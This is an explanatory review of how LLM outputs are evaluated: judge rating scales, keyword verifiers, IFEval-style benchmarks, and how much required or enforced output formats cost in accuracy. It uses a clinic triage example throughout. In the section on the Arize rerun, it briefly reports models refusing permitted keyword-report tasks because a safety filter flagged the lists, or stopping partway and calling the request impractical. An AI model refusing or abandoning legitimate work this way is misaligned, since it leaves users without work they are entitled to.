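Scale was the most important choice for toxicity when the results included the poorly performing −3 to 3 scale. Among the other three scales, it mattered about half as much as the model. Changing the model also reversed the direction of the error in 83% of comparisons, turning a judge that scored too high into one that scored too low, or the reverse. Vaugrante and Hagendorff conclude that the model is the dominant source of variation. That is right for whether a judge scores too high or too low overall, but not for the size of errors on individual sentences. Scale affected those errors more than the model did on both tasks, although for toxicity this was true only when −3 to 3 was included.

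In the older study, agreement with the humans also varied more between judges than between scales. On the 0-5 scale, GPT-4o's agreement was 0.816 and Mistral's was 0.596, a gap of 0.22. Changing the scale changed each judge's agreement by no more than about 0.07. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay marking, found a gap between the harshest and most lenient judges of 15–33% of the score range, while pairs of trained human raters differed by 0.7–1.0%.

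An evaluator with a limited budget should therefore spend more on comparing judges than on comparing sensible scales. Averaging judges also helps. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that combining three different models, with prompts and scales free to vary, cut the average error by about 35%. For toxicity, combining three scales with the same model cut it by less than 5% once they excluded the −3 to 3 scale.

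### How many points a judge really uses

A scale with more points can separate replies more finely only if the judge uses the extra points. In *The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026), three judges scored 15,406 replies using several formats. On the 0-100 scale, the judges used only 33 to 37 of the 101 values, and between 75% and nearly 100% of their scores were multiples of five.

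To measure how finely a scale separates the replies in practice, the researchers divided 1 by the chance that two random replies get the same score. If that chance is one in seven, the scale works like one with seven equally used points. By this measure, the 0-100 scale was equivalent to 7.0 to 9.9 points and the 1-5 scale to 3.3 to 4.2. The 0-100 scale has about twenty times as many points as the 1-5 scale, but it was only two to three times as fine.

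The extra distinctions on a finer scale may not correspond to real differences in quality. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) describes an earlier test in which a judge's scores on a 10-point scale matched only three levels of human scores, with everything from 6 to 10 in one group. Allowing fractions may not help much either. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 could award half points but gave each of 15 law essays either 3.5 or 7.5.

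Judges' tendency to give certain numbers also explains why unusual ranges work poorly. When Kim and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini for a score between 6.2 and 7.2, it gave 7.0 in 58.5% of cases, which converts to 80 out of 100. On a 0-5 scale, it most often gave the maximum, which converts to 100. Telling the judge to give the maximum to a fully correct or excellent answer reduced the share of scores more than 10 points away from their 0-5 equivalents from 64.8% to 3.2% on mathematics problems, but only from 97.1% to 71.6% on open-ended requests.

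Describing every point in words has less support. *Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge for clinical data summaries* compared a judge's relevance ratings with physicians' ratings. Agreement was 0.75 with no descriptions, 0.76 with descriptions of the two ends and 0.71 with a description of every point. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's toxicity test, prompts that described every point improved agreement, but they also added examples and a reasoning procedure.

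### Picking a scale for a new task

For the clinic's safety judge, a 0-5 scale with fractions is a sensible default, though the evidence for preferring it to 0-100 is weak. The prompt should define what earns a 0 and what earns a 5. If the clinic wants to pick the best of several replies, it may prefer 0-100, which produces fewer ties. Gondara and colleagues found that the top score was tied for 60–66% of prompts on 1-5 and for 40–47% on 0-100.

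The clinic should then have its doctors score a sample of real replies on the same scale, and compute the ICC and the average gap separately for each type of message. If the consistency ICC is high but the agreement ICC is low, the judge ranks replies much as the doctors do but scores them too low or too high, and the clinic can move its cut-off. If both ICCs are low and the average gap is large, a different judge or a clearer prompt is more likely to help than a different scale. The clinic should keep the scale it chooses. If it has to change scales, it should rescore the old replies instead of converting their scores.

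## Writing keyword rules that a program can check

Unlike a rating scale, a required keyword leaves the model free to write the rest of its answer. The clinic might ask for advice in plain prose and add, "Use the word 'emergency' at least twice." Someone then has to write a verifier to score answers against that rule.

### How a verifier works

Suppose the model replies, "This could be an EMERGENCY. Go to the emergency department now." The verifier lowercases the text, replaces the punctuation with spaces, and splits it at the spaces into a list of 11 words. It then counts the entries equal to "emergency" and finds 2. The rule requires at least 2, so the verifier returns true.

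A program that skipped the clean-up would count only one match, because "EMERGENCY." has capitals and a full stop, and the reply would fail. But the clean-up can also cause errors. Replacing hyphens with spaces turns the label SELF-CARE into "self" and "care", so a search for the single word "self-care" never succeeds. The programmer can fix this by cleaning the keyword in the same way and searching for its parts side by side. The same method can find phrases such as "chest pain".

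The same program can enforce a ban on a word by requiring a count of 0, but it can check only what appears in the reply. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) gives the example of an instruction to read each file individually. Following that instruction leaves no trace in the output. The clinic would have the same problem if it told the model to check the patient's medication list before answering.

### False matches and misses

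The clinic must also decide whether the keyword has to be a whole word or can be part of a longer one. The table shows the result of each rule for some possible replies.

| Keyword | Text in the reply | Whole words only | Anywhere in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| emergency | "this is not an emergency" | match | match |
| emergency | "we treat such emergencies daily" | no match | no match |
| emergency | "call 999 now" | no match | no match |
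| emergency | "vaya a urgencias ahora" | no match | no match |
| ER | "ask her to rest" | no match | match |
| ambulance | "ambulances can reach you quickly" | no match | match |

Matching whole words prevents the program from finding "ER" inside "her", but it rejects "ambulances" when the keyword is "ambulance". Programmers can instead reduce each word to its stem before comparing, which catches plurals but creates new false matches. The widely used Porter stemmer reduces both "emergency" and "emerge" to "emerg", so "symptoms may emerge later" would count as a match for "emergency".

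Negation is harder to handle. The program could reject any match that closely follows "not", but then it would also reject "Do not wait, this is an emergency". Adding synonyms such as "999" to the list catches more correct replies, but it also matches more sentences like "there is no need to call 999".

Adapting a keyword rule to another language takes more than translating the keyword. Chinese, for instance, doesn't put spaces between words, so a program can't find the words by splitting the text at spaces. *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026) notes that most benchmarks with checkable instructions focus on English, although M-IFEval has its own rules for French, Japanese and Spanish.

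A model judge could recognise synonyms and negations, but it may be too lenient about rules that a program can check exactly. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) cites an experiment in which Harada and colleagues gave models ten checkable instructions at once. The measured success rate was 0.657 with a model judge and 0.213 with a program.

### IFEval and its four scores

IFEval, the 2023 test by Zhou and colleagues, made this kind of checking standard. Four of its 25 kinds of instruction concern keywords or letters: include certain words, use a word a given number of times, avoid certain words, and use a letter a given number of times. Others set the length or layout, or forbid commas, and one requires an answer from a fixed set.

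The researchers attached one to three instructions to simple requests such as "write an essay". Random combinations can conflict, as when one instruction asks for five paragraphs and another for fewer than 20 words. The researchers therefore used a language model to find and remove illogical prompts, then had a model rephrase the rest and checked each one by hand. The result was 541 prompts containing 834 instructions, according to *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction* (2026).

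*Strict* scoring checks the reply exactly as the model wrote it. This can fail a reply for trivial reasons, such as putting a required closing phrase in bold, which adds asterisks. *Loose* scoring checks eight versions of each reply, which are the original and the seven made by removing the asterisks, the first line, the last line, or any combination of these. An instruction passes if any version satisfies it. Removing the first line gets rid of openings like "Sure, here it is:", but it can also let replies pass that break the instruction. A reply that is too long may pass once a line is removed, and so may one that uses a forbidden word only in its first line.

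The evaluator can also compute accuracy over instructions or over prompts. Instruction-level accuracy is the share of all instructions that the model followed, and prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts in which it followed every instruction. The table applies both scoring rules to four short replies, with a slash marking a line break.

| Instructions | Reply | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
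| Use "ambulance"; at most 20 words | "Call an ambulance now and unlock your front door." | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Use "pharmacy"; end with "Call us if this changes." | "Try a cream from the pharmacy. \*\*Call us if this changes.\*\*" | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| No commas; use "water" at least twice | "Sure, here is my advice: / Rest and drink plenty of water." | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Use "doctor" | "See your GP this week." | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |

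The model's instruction-level accuracy is 43% under strict scoring (3 of 7 instructions followed) and 71% under loose scoring (5 of 7). Its prompt-level accuracy, which counts only prompts where it followed every instruction, is 25% under strict scoring (1 of 4 prompts) and 50% under loose scoring (2 of 4). If the clinic's software needs every rule to hold exactly, the strict prompt-level accuracy of 25% is the relevant figure.

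The gaps are smaller on the real test. GPT-4 scored 76.9% at the prompt level and 83.6% at the instruction level under strict scoring, and 79.3% and 85.4% under loose scoring. Google's PaLM 2 Small ranged from 43.1% to 59.1% across the same four measures.

Published IFEval figures aren't always comparable, because papers report different scores. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) averages all four scores, which would give 47% for the replies in the table. *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning* (2026) uses only the loose instruction-level score, which would give 71%.

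### Why IFEval no longer separates strong models

Current models score so high on IFEval that the remaining differences mean little. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) reports 94.0% for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5. LLM Reference's *IFEval* page, which collects published scores, lists Sarvam-105B at 96.5% and LFM3-1.7B at 96.66%. LFM3-1.7B is small enough that a compressed version fits in about 1 gigabyte of memory, according to Liquid AI's *Introducing LFM3* (2026), so its higher score is hardly evidence that it follows instructions better than Opus in general.

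The test is also too small to measure small differences in accuracy reliably. Each of the 541 prompts accounts for 0.18 percentage points of prompt-level accuracy, so if both top scores are prompt-level figures, they differ by less than one prompt. The standard error of a 95% score on 541 prompts is about 0.9 percentage points.

Keyword rules were easy even for older models. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), GPT-4o included the required keywords in 98% of cases and used them the required number of times in 96%. It wrote the requested number of sentences in only 73% of cases.

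Success on IFEval doesn't carry over well to unfamiliar rules. In Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-VL-3B for Better and Faster Vision Capabilities for the Edge*, the small model Gemma 4 E4B scores 87.9% on IFEval but 39.2% on IFBench, which uses different rules. Kutomanov describes a test by Dong and colleagues that presents each IFEval task in several similar versions and gives credit only if the model passes them all. Models lost between 18.3% (GPT-5) and 61.8% of their original scores. Some of that loss comes from the scoring method, since a model with an independent 95% chance of passing each version would pass all of four versions only 81% of the time.

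### A grammar for rules about words

Evaluators can make a keyword rule harder by specifying where the word must go. Ren, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *LexInstructEval*, devised a formal grammar for such rules. Each rule has a *procedure* that locates a piece of text, a *relation* that states the comparison, and a *value* to compare with. Suppose the clinic wants the first sentence of the last paragraph to contain "ambulance". In the grammar, this becomes:

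- Procedure: paragraph @-1, then sentence @1
- Relation: contain
- Value: "ambulance"

The symbol @ selects an item by its position, and -1 means the last one. To check for a word in the first sentence of the last paragraph, the verifier splits the reply into paragraphs, splits the last one into sentences, and searches the first sentence for the word. The symbol # counts items, so a rule can also require exactly three sentences in the second paragraph. A rule that covers every paragraph fails if any paragraph fails.

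The grammar also blocks meaningless rules. For example, "greater than" works only with a count, so no rule can require the text of a sentence to be greater than 5. The researchers used templates to turn the formal rules into ordinary instructions, which a language model and then human annotators checked. The benchmark has 2,475 items, 1,243 in English and 1,232 in Chinese. On a sample of 500 cases, the verifier agreed with human experts 97% of the time.

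These rules were much harder than IFEval's for the models of 2025. Under strict scoring, OpenAI's o3 did best with 70.2%. The best model from another company, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 50.9%, and Claude Opus 4 scored 37.0%. Loose scoring added 8.2 points to Gemini's score and 4.0 to o3's, so more of Gemini's failures came from stray formatting or extra lines.

For the two models the researchers examined most closely, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, an extra level of nesting usually lowered accuracy more than an extra simple rule did. The researchers also found that o3 scored 13 points higher in Chinese than in English, and concluded that performance depends heavily on language. The evidence for that conclusion is weaker because they built the two sets separately instead of translating one into the other, so the Chinese items may have been easier.

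### Reports with hundreds of required words

The number of keywords can also make the task difficult. Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, asked 20 models to write a business report containing between 10 and 500 prescribed words. They took the words from companies' annual filings with the US financial regulator and ran each model five times at each list length. A model could satisfy the verifier by copying the list, so they repeated the request whenever a reply was a bare list, a refusal or an incoherent report.

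The table shows the average share of the required words that four of the models included.

| Model | 10 words | 100 words | 250 words | 500 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.0% | 49.0% | 22.2% | 15.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 94.4% | 77.2% | 42.9% |
| o3, high reasoning effort | 100% | 98.2% | 97.8% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 98.4% | 84.8% | 68.9% |

These percentages are the average share of required words that a report contained, not the share of reports that contained them all. With 250 required words, o3's 97.8% means that an average report was missing five or six. The weakest models levelled off at about 7–15%, and even these scores may overstate how well they followed the instruction, because a business report would contain some of the words even if the model ignored the list. An evaluator could measure that baseline by asking for a report without giving the list.

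Most failures were *omissions*, in which the word was absent, and the rest were *modifications*, in which the model used a related form. The program counted a modification if the reply contained at least the first 80% of the word's letters. "Strategic" counts as a modification of "strategy" because it shares the first 7 of its 8 letters. But "accountable", which the paper gives as a modification of "accountability", shares only the first 9 of its 14 letters, so the stated rule would count it as an omission. The paper therefore probably overstates how often models left a word out entirely.

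With 150 to 200 required words, models were most prone to miss words near the end of the list. With 500 required words, o3 wrote only about 1,500 tokens, so it would have needed a keyword roughly every three words to include them all. A model judge rated the coherence of its reports below the researchers' threshold for a plausible business report. Most other models stayed coherent, including Grok 3, whose reports were about as short.

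*Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* describes a May 2026 rerun by Arize, which sells software for monitoring AI agents. Three of the original models gave similar results again, but the new models included all 500 words, so Arize expanded the vocabulary to 10,000. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to drop words at around 750, while GPT-5.5 still included 99% of the words at 5,000.

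The new models also failed in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 often refused because the long lists contained combinations of words that its safety filter flagged as dangerous, even after Arize removed suspicious ones. Beyond 5,000 words, Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its whole output budget on reasoning and wrote little or none of the report. GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped partway and wrote that the request was impractical. A keyword count records all of these failures as missing words, but an evaluator would want to know which one occurred.

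Arize presents the results as a tenfold improvement in following instructions, but concedes that the test measures only the inclusion of named items. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this caveat is important. It tested models on conversations containing one to three checkable rules, most of them harder than including a word. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, but satisfied every rule in only 48.4% of the tasks. The same model can include thousands of required words in a report, so the number of rules a model can follow depends heavily on what the rules require.

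### Obeying the rule and giving the right advice

All these tests use keywords to check whether a model follows instructions, so a verifier should fail a reply that says "call 999" when the prompt required "ambulance". But evaluators also use keywords as evidence of content. The clinic might search replies for "ambulance" to estimate how often a model sends patients to emergency care, without telling the model to use the word. That search would miss "call 999" and wrongly count "you don't need an ambulance". The 97% agreement that Ren and colleagues report shows that a program can apply a rule about wording as people understand it, but not that the wording indicates good advice.

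Keywords work best as evidence when it is hard to give a correct reply without them. For its college-level questions, the *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) mostly kept problems with short answers that string matching or simple rules could check. Medical advice can be worded in many more ways, so the clinic needs to compare the results of the keyword check with its doctors' judgement.

Suppose the doctors read 200 replies from one model and find that 80 tell the patient to get emergency help. "Ambulance" appears in 60 of those 80 and in 10 of the other 120. The keyword therefore matches 75% of the replies that give emergency advice, and one match in seven is false. Counting matches gives a rate of emergency advice of 35%, when the true rate is 40%.

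That may be close enough for a rough estimate, but the error can differ between models. Suppose a second model also gives emergency advice in 80 of 200 replies, but only 40 of those contain "ambulance" because it more often says "call 999". With the same 10 false matches, its estimated rate is 25%. The two models give emergency advice equally often, but their estimated rates differ by 10 points. The clinic therefore has to check the keyword separately for each model it compares.

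It also has to repeat the check after any change to the prompt, because models told to use "ambulance" may include the word almost every time, whatever they advise.

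## Asking for the format, enforcing it, or adding it afterwards

Once the clinic has chosen its labels, it has to get one of them from each reply. It can ask for a label in the prompt, with a line such as "Reply with exactly one word: URGENT, ROUTINE or SELF-CARE". It can enforce the format through constrained decoding, which prevents any other reply. It can also let the model answer in its own words and turn the answer into a label afterwards.

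The choice affects the score. *ClaimDB* (2026), a benchmark in which models check claims against databases, points out that a model under constrained decoding always returns a valid label. With three labels, even a model that guesses will be right about a third of the time. A model that is only instructed to use the format can still lose points when its answer can't be parsed. If an evaluator enforces the format for one model and only requests it from another, their scores aren't directly comparable.

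Most research on this choice concerns JSON, a notation that programs use to exchange data. It writes data as named fields inside braces, so a triage answer might read {"reasoning": "chest pain on and off since lunch", "answer": "URGENT"}. A *schema* lists the fields that a reply must contain and what may go in each.

### How masking works

At each step, constrained decoding sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and scales up the others so that they again add up to 1. Researchers call this *masking*. If *p*(*x*) is the model's probability for token *x*, given everything written so far, the masked probability is

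*p*′(*x*) = *p*(*x*) / (sum of *p* over all allowed tokens) if *x* is allowed, and 0 otherwise.

The program also has to determine which tokens are allowed at each point. *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual tool, a *finite-state machine*, which is a set of states with rules for moving between them. In the clinic's machine, the first state allows any token that begins one of the three labels. If the model writes "URG", the machine moves to a state that allows only the rest of "URGENT", and then to one that allows only the end signal.

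Masking takes some extra computation. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, found that enforcement slowed two small open-weight models by a factor of 1.05 to 1.27 when they wrote JSON. *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026) reports a substantial overhead, and lower task performance in some small models.

### How masking can change the answer

Masking can also change which label the model gives. Suppose each label is a single token, and the model's reply to a message about chest pain would begin with "It" 60% of the time, as in "It could be your heart". Of the replies that begin this way, 70% would recommend URGENT, 20% ROUTINE and 10% SELF-CARE. The table compares the masked probabilities with the labels the model would reach if it could write freely.

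| First token | Probability | After masking | Share of free replies that reach this label |
|---|---|---|---|
| It | 0.60 | 0 | – |
| ROUTINE | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.37 |
| URGENT | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| SELF-CARE | 0.05 | 0.125 | 0.11 |

If the model can write freely, URGENT has a probability of 0.52 (0.10 + 0.60 × 0.70) and ROUTINE has 0.37 (0.25 + 0.60 × 0.20). Masking discards the 60% of replies that begin with "It", which account for most of URGENT's probability. ROUTINE then becomes the most likely answer, at 0.25/0.40 = 0.625.

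A second distortion affects labels of several tokens. Suppose that SELF-CARE splits into "SELF" and "-CARE", and that a patient writes that she has taken a whole packet of sleeping tablets. The model would begin its reply with "SELF" 50% of the time, and 90% of those replies would continue with "-HARM RISK". It would begin with URGENT 30% of the time, with ROUTINE 10% and with something else the remaining 10%. For simplicity, assume that it always stops after a complete label.

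Step-by-step masking allows "SELF" because that token can begin a valid label. The mask then removes "-HARM" and leaves only "-CARE", regardless of how unlikely that continuation was. The resulting label tells a patient who took an overdose to look after herself at home.

The alternative is to condition on the whole label. The program computes the probability *P*(*y*) that the model writes each complete label *y*, then divides by the total for all the listed labels:

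*P*′(*y*) = *P*(*y*) / (sum of *P* over the listed labels).

| Label | Probability of the whole label | Step-by-step masking | Exact conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SELF-CARE | 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| URGENT | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| ROUTINE | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

With three labels, this takes three short calculations. The clinic could get the same probabilities by sampling unmasked replies until one is a valid label, which here would take 2.2 attempts on average. Long outputs such as JSON have far too many valid strings to calculate the probability of each. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, list several methods that approximate exact conditioning by sampling.

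Exact conditioning would still give ROUTINE 0.625 in the chest pain case, because it also discards the replies that begin with "It", which are not valid labels. To recover the model's preference for URGENT, the clinic has to let the model write those replies.

### The dispute of 2024

These examples show that a format can change an answer, but not how often it does. Researchers have therefore measured how much a required format lowers performance across many models and tasks.

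In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) brought the question to wide attention. They tested five small or mid-sized models on three reasoning tasks and four classification tasks, varying how strictly the models had to follow a format. The models generally did worse on the reasoning tasks when the format was stricter. For example, GPT-3.5 Turbo solved 76% of grade-school maths problems from GSM8K in plain text, but 49% when the prompt required JSON with a given schema.

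Part of the damage came from the order of the fields. In the Last Letter task, the model had to join the last letters of several names. With JSON mode, a setting intended to make the output valid JSON, GPT-3.5 Turbo put the "answer" field before the "reason" field every time, so it gave its answer before doing any reasoning.

On classification tasks, by contrast, JSON mode was competitive and sometimes the best method. It greatly helped Gemini 1.5 Flash choose among 49 possible diagnoses. The researchers suggest that restricting the possible answers prevented mistakes in selecting one.

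Will Kurt of .txt, a company that sells constrained decoding, replied in *Say What You Mean* that the prompts for free text and for JSON were not equivalent. One JSON-mode prompt told the model that it "must use the tool" without naming a tool, mentioning JSON or giving a schema. Kurt wrote new prompts that showed the required structure and reran the three reasoning tasks on Llama-3-8B. The model now did as well with enforced output as with free output, or slightly better, scoring 78% against 77% on GSM8K, 77% against 73% on Last Letter and 44% against 41% on Shuffled Objects, which asks who holds what after a series of swaps.

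The company has an interest in this result, but its criticism of the prompts is sound. Its claim that structure improves performance is weaker, because the four-point lead on Last Letter amounts to only six of 150 questions. Castillo (2024), in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, reproduced the result for Llama-3-8B and then tested GPT-4o-mini. The format made little difference to GPT-4o-mini on GSM8K and Last Letter, but on Shuffled Objects accuracy fell from 95% in free text to 90% with an enforced schema, and from 93% to 66% when the prompt included three worked examples. Better prompts therefore removed the loss of accuracy for Llama-3-8B, but not for GPT-4o-mini on Shuffled Objects.

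### The request or the enforcement

Later studies tried to find out where the cost comes from. An evaluator can split it in two by adding a condition in which the prompt requests the format but nothing enforces it:

format cost = (free − requested) + (requested − enforced).

The first bracket is the drop in score from asking for the format, and the second is the drop from enforcing it. The largest of these studies and one of the smaller ones reached opposite conclusions.

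Lee and colleagues tested six open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and four commercial models. The questions covered competition maths, graduate-level science and logic puzzles, and the formats were JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. With thinking mode off, all six open-weight models lost accuracy on average, by 0.9 to 6.6 points when the prompt requested a format and by 2.3 to 8.7 points when the decoder also enforced it.

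The researchers then compared replies to the same prompt with and without enforcement for 72 combinations of open-weight model, task and format. They found a statistically significant effect in 39, and in 36 of those the effect appeared when the format was only requested. On average, asking for the format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Enforcement raised the share of replies in a valid format from 55.7% to 92.2% without improving accuracy.

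They also found a likely reason, which is that asking for JSON seems to make some models skip part of their working. About 71% of the formatted replies were shorter than the free reply to the same question, typically by 162 tokens. Models were most likely to turn a right answer into a wrong one when the format made the reply much shorter or much longer.

The format request also harmed writing. When models had to write in LaTeX, a notation for typesetting documents, a model judge gave their texts lower marks. The marks stayed low after the researchers removed the LaTeX commands, so the markup alone didn't explain them.

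The newer commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano, by contrast, did slightly better on average when the prompt requested a format than in free text. But when the decoder forced GPT-5.4-nano to write XML, its accuracy on competition maths fell by 59 points, and it filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints". This did not happen with enforced JSON, and the researchers suspect that the model's training in structured output covered only JSON.

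Verma mainly blamed enforcement. The experiment used 200 GSM8K questions, five random seeds and three open-weight models, again with thinking mode off.

| | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in free text | 90.9% | 73.8% | 83.9% |
| Accuracy with JSON requested | 95.1% | 79.5% | 80.5% |
| Accuracy with JSON enforced | 93.9% | 75.1% | 55.2% |
| Cost of request (points) | −4.2 | −5.7 | 3.4 |
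| Cost of enforcement (points) | 1.2 | 4.4 | 25.3 |

Enforcement lowered accuracy in all three models, though Verma describes the enforced result for gpt-oss-20b as noisy. The first two models still scored higher with enforced JSON than in free text, so using JSON did not lower their accuracy overall. The main evidence against enforcement is therefore the 25-point loss in Llama-3.1-8B. That loss is too large to be chance and would matter to a clinic using that model, but it is weak evidence about models in general.

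### Models near their limits

Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, argues that how much a required format hurts performance depends on the model's spare capacity. The main test used 100 of the hardest problems in a set of competition maths questions. The unusually heavy JSON schema required the model to restate the problem, estimate its difficulty, list every known value with its unit and role, describe a strategy and its pitfalls, verify each step, and propose another way to check the answer. As a control, Fan used a separate prompt to request the same contents in ordinary prose.

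| Model | Free reasoning | Detailed prose | Heavy JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

The extra contents lowered Haiku's score by 8 points and the JSON lowered it by another 28, while Sonnet's score barely dropped. On the easier GSM8K problems, no model showed a significant effect. Fan concludes that writing valid JSON competes with reasoning for the same capacity, and that this lowers scores only for models close to their limits.

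Haiku, however, lost accuracy mostly because it ran out of tokens. Fan capped replies at 2,048 tokens, and 49% of Haiku's JSON replies reached the cap. Of those 49 replies, 45 were wrong, which accounts for nearly all of Haiku's errors. When Fan raised the cap to 8,192 tokens, Haiku's accuracy rose to 84.0%, less than 5 points below its score in free text. Sonnet rarely reached the cap because it writes much less. On problems that both models solved, Sonnet used a median of 94 tokens and Haiku used 665.

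GPT-4o-mini is better evidence for Fan's theory. It never reached the cap and still lost 28 points, and a larger cap didn't help. The evidence from stronger models is less conclusive. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on 133 problems from AIME, a maths competition, but the difference is seven problems and could be chance.

The result for Sonnet is also less certain than it looks. In a later check, Sonnet scored 60% and 63% with the heavy schema, compared with 93% in an earlier batch, while its scores in the other conditions stayed the same. Fan attributes the drop to a change in the provider's servers. Even if that is right, the change affected only the heavy schema, which then lowered Sonnet's score by about 30 points.

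### The finding of no effect

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, report that a structured output format had no causal effect on GPT-4o in 43 of 48 cases. They tested eight reasoning tasks in the data formats JSON, XML and YAML. For each combination of task and format, they asked the same questions in plain text and in the format, and tested whether more answers changed in one direction than in the other. They repeated this with several versions of the instructions and pooled the results.

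Eight tasks and three formats make 24 combinations, but Yuan and colleagues counted each one twice, at significance levels of 5% and 10%, to reach 48. The format had a significant effect in 2 of the 24 combinations at the 5% level and in 3 at the 10% level. If the format never mattered, we would expect about 1.2 and 2.4 such results by chance. Two of the three effects were losses and one was a gain, so the data are consistent with the format having no effect on GPT-4o's performance on these tasks.

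However, a non-significant result doesn't prove that there was no effect. On a test about running computer systems, JSON raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 25% to 33%, and this still counted as no effect. The researchers mostly requested the format without enforcing it, and their schema had only a reasoning field and an answer field. Among small models, the format or the instructions had an effect in 7 of 24 cases, while the format consistently had no effect on OpenAI's reasoning model o3.

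### Why the results differ

Haiku 4.5 lost no accuracy with a schema in the experiments by Lee and colleagues, but it lost 36 points in Fan's. Both studies used competition maths, but the schema used by Lee and colleagues had only a reasoning field and an answer field. Fan also tried a light schema of that kind. Haiku scored 90.3% with it, compared with 86.0% in free text and 55.3% with the heavy schema in the same set of runs. The two studies therefore agree about Haiku when the schemas are similar.

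The effect of a format also depends on how difficult the problems are. Asking for JSON raised Qwen3-8B's score by 4.2 points on Verma's grade-school problems but lowered it by 9.1 points on the competition problems that Lee and colleagues used. Enforcing JSON increased that loss to 15.6 points. GPT-4o's score did not drop significantly on GSM8K in either Yuan's study or Fan's, but it fell by 12 points on the hard problems with Fan's heavy schema. Easy tasks can hide the harm a format does because a model can skip some of its working and still get the answer.

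A schema can help when it prompts the kind of work a question needs. On graduate-level multiple-choice questions, Fan's schema asked for an analysis of each option. With it, Haiku gained 15 points on law, where comparing the options is useful, but lost 13 on physics, where the model has to derive the answer.

Thinking mode can distort the comparison in either direction. A model in this mode writes out its reasoning before the visible answer, so the format applies only after most of the reasoning is done. When Lee and colleagues turned thinking mode on, the performance drop caused by the format nearly disappeared on reasoning tasks. But thinking also uses tokens. With thinking mode on in Verma's first run, Qwen3-8B scored only 27.2% in free text because replies hit the token limit before reaching an answer. These cut-off replies, rather than the format, produced the 27-point effect. Verma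 noticed the problem because the model normally scores above 90% on those questions.

Errors in extracting the answers can also be mistaken for a drop in performance caused by the format. Lee and colleagues found that their original scoring program missed correct answers inside the markup, and they replaced it with a model judge for the maths problems.

These factors do not explain why enforcement lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 25 points but Qwen3-8B's by only 1.2 on the same questions with the same schema. In Kurt's test, the closely related Llama-3-8B did slightly better on GSM8K with enforcement than without, so the wording of the prompt or the details of the grammar may be responsible. A model's training may also matter. In *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, Schall and de Melo compared 11 models and found that constrained decoding often helped base models, which have not learned to follow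 instructions, but frequently hurt instruction-tuned models on tasks that required generating text.

On balance, the evidence suggests that a simple schema with room for reasoning lowers recent commercial models' scores only slightly, at least when they write JSON. Smaller open-weight models may lose several points, and a few combinations of model and grammar fail badly. An evaluator can detect such a failure by running a sample of questions in all three conditions (free, requested and enforced) and recording how many replies reach the token limit.

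### From JSON to a one-word label

Findings on JSON apply only partly to the clinic's labels. A one-word label has no brackets to close or fields to fill, so it avoids most of the burden of Fan's heavy schema. But like Fan's shortest schema, which had only an answer field, it leaves the model no room to write out its reasoning. GPT-4o scored 17% on the hard maths problems with that schema and 59% once Fan added a reasoning field.

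A theoretical reason for this is that a language model does a fixed amount of sequential computation for each token, so it can work through a long problem only by writing intermediate steps. Lee and colleagues cite a proof by Banerjee and colleagues that a model restricted to a finite set of outputs, with no tokens for reasoning, can solve only a limited class of problems.

Whether this matters depends on the task. Hammal and colleagues forced OLMo 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, to answer immediately. The table compares these answers with those the model gave when it could reason first.

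| Task | Reasoning allowed | Answer only |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths) | 84.9% | 16.1% |
| ARC (science, multiple choice) | 83.7% | 79.5% |
| CommonsenseQA (multiple choice) | 77.2% | 78.0% |

Most triage is probably closer to the multiple-choice questions than to the maths. A model can recognise crushing chest pain as an emergency without writing out its reasons, and Tam and colleagues' diagnosis results suggest that a fixed list may even help. Other messages need several steps. To decide whether a child has had too much paracetamol, for example, the model has to add up the doses and compare the total with the child's weight. An average over all messages could easily hide a large drop in accuracy on messages like this, so the clinic should test them separately.

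Format cost also measures only accuracy, so it misses other changes. For example, *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) found that models gave a narrower range of answers when they had to reply in JSON.

### Reasoning first, formatting second

Although these studies disagree about why format requirements reduce performance, several of them recommend letting the model finish its reasoning before the format applies. The simplest way to do this is to put the reasoning field before the answer field in the schema. This prevents the mistake that GPT-3.5 Turbo made with Last Letter and adds only the extra tokens.

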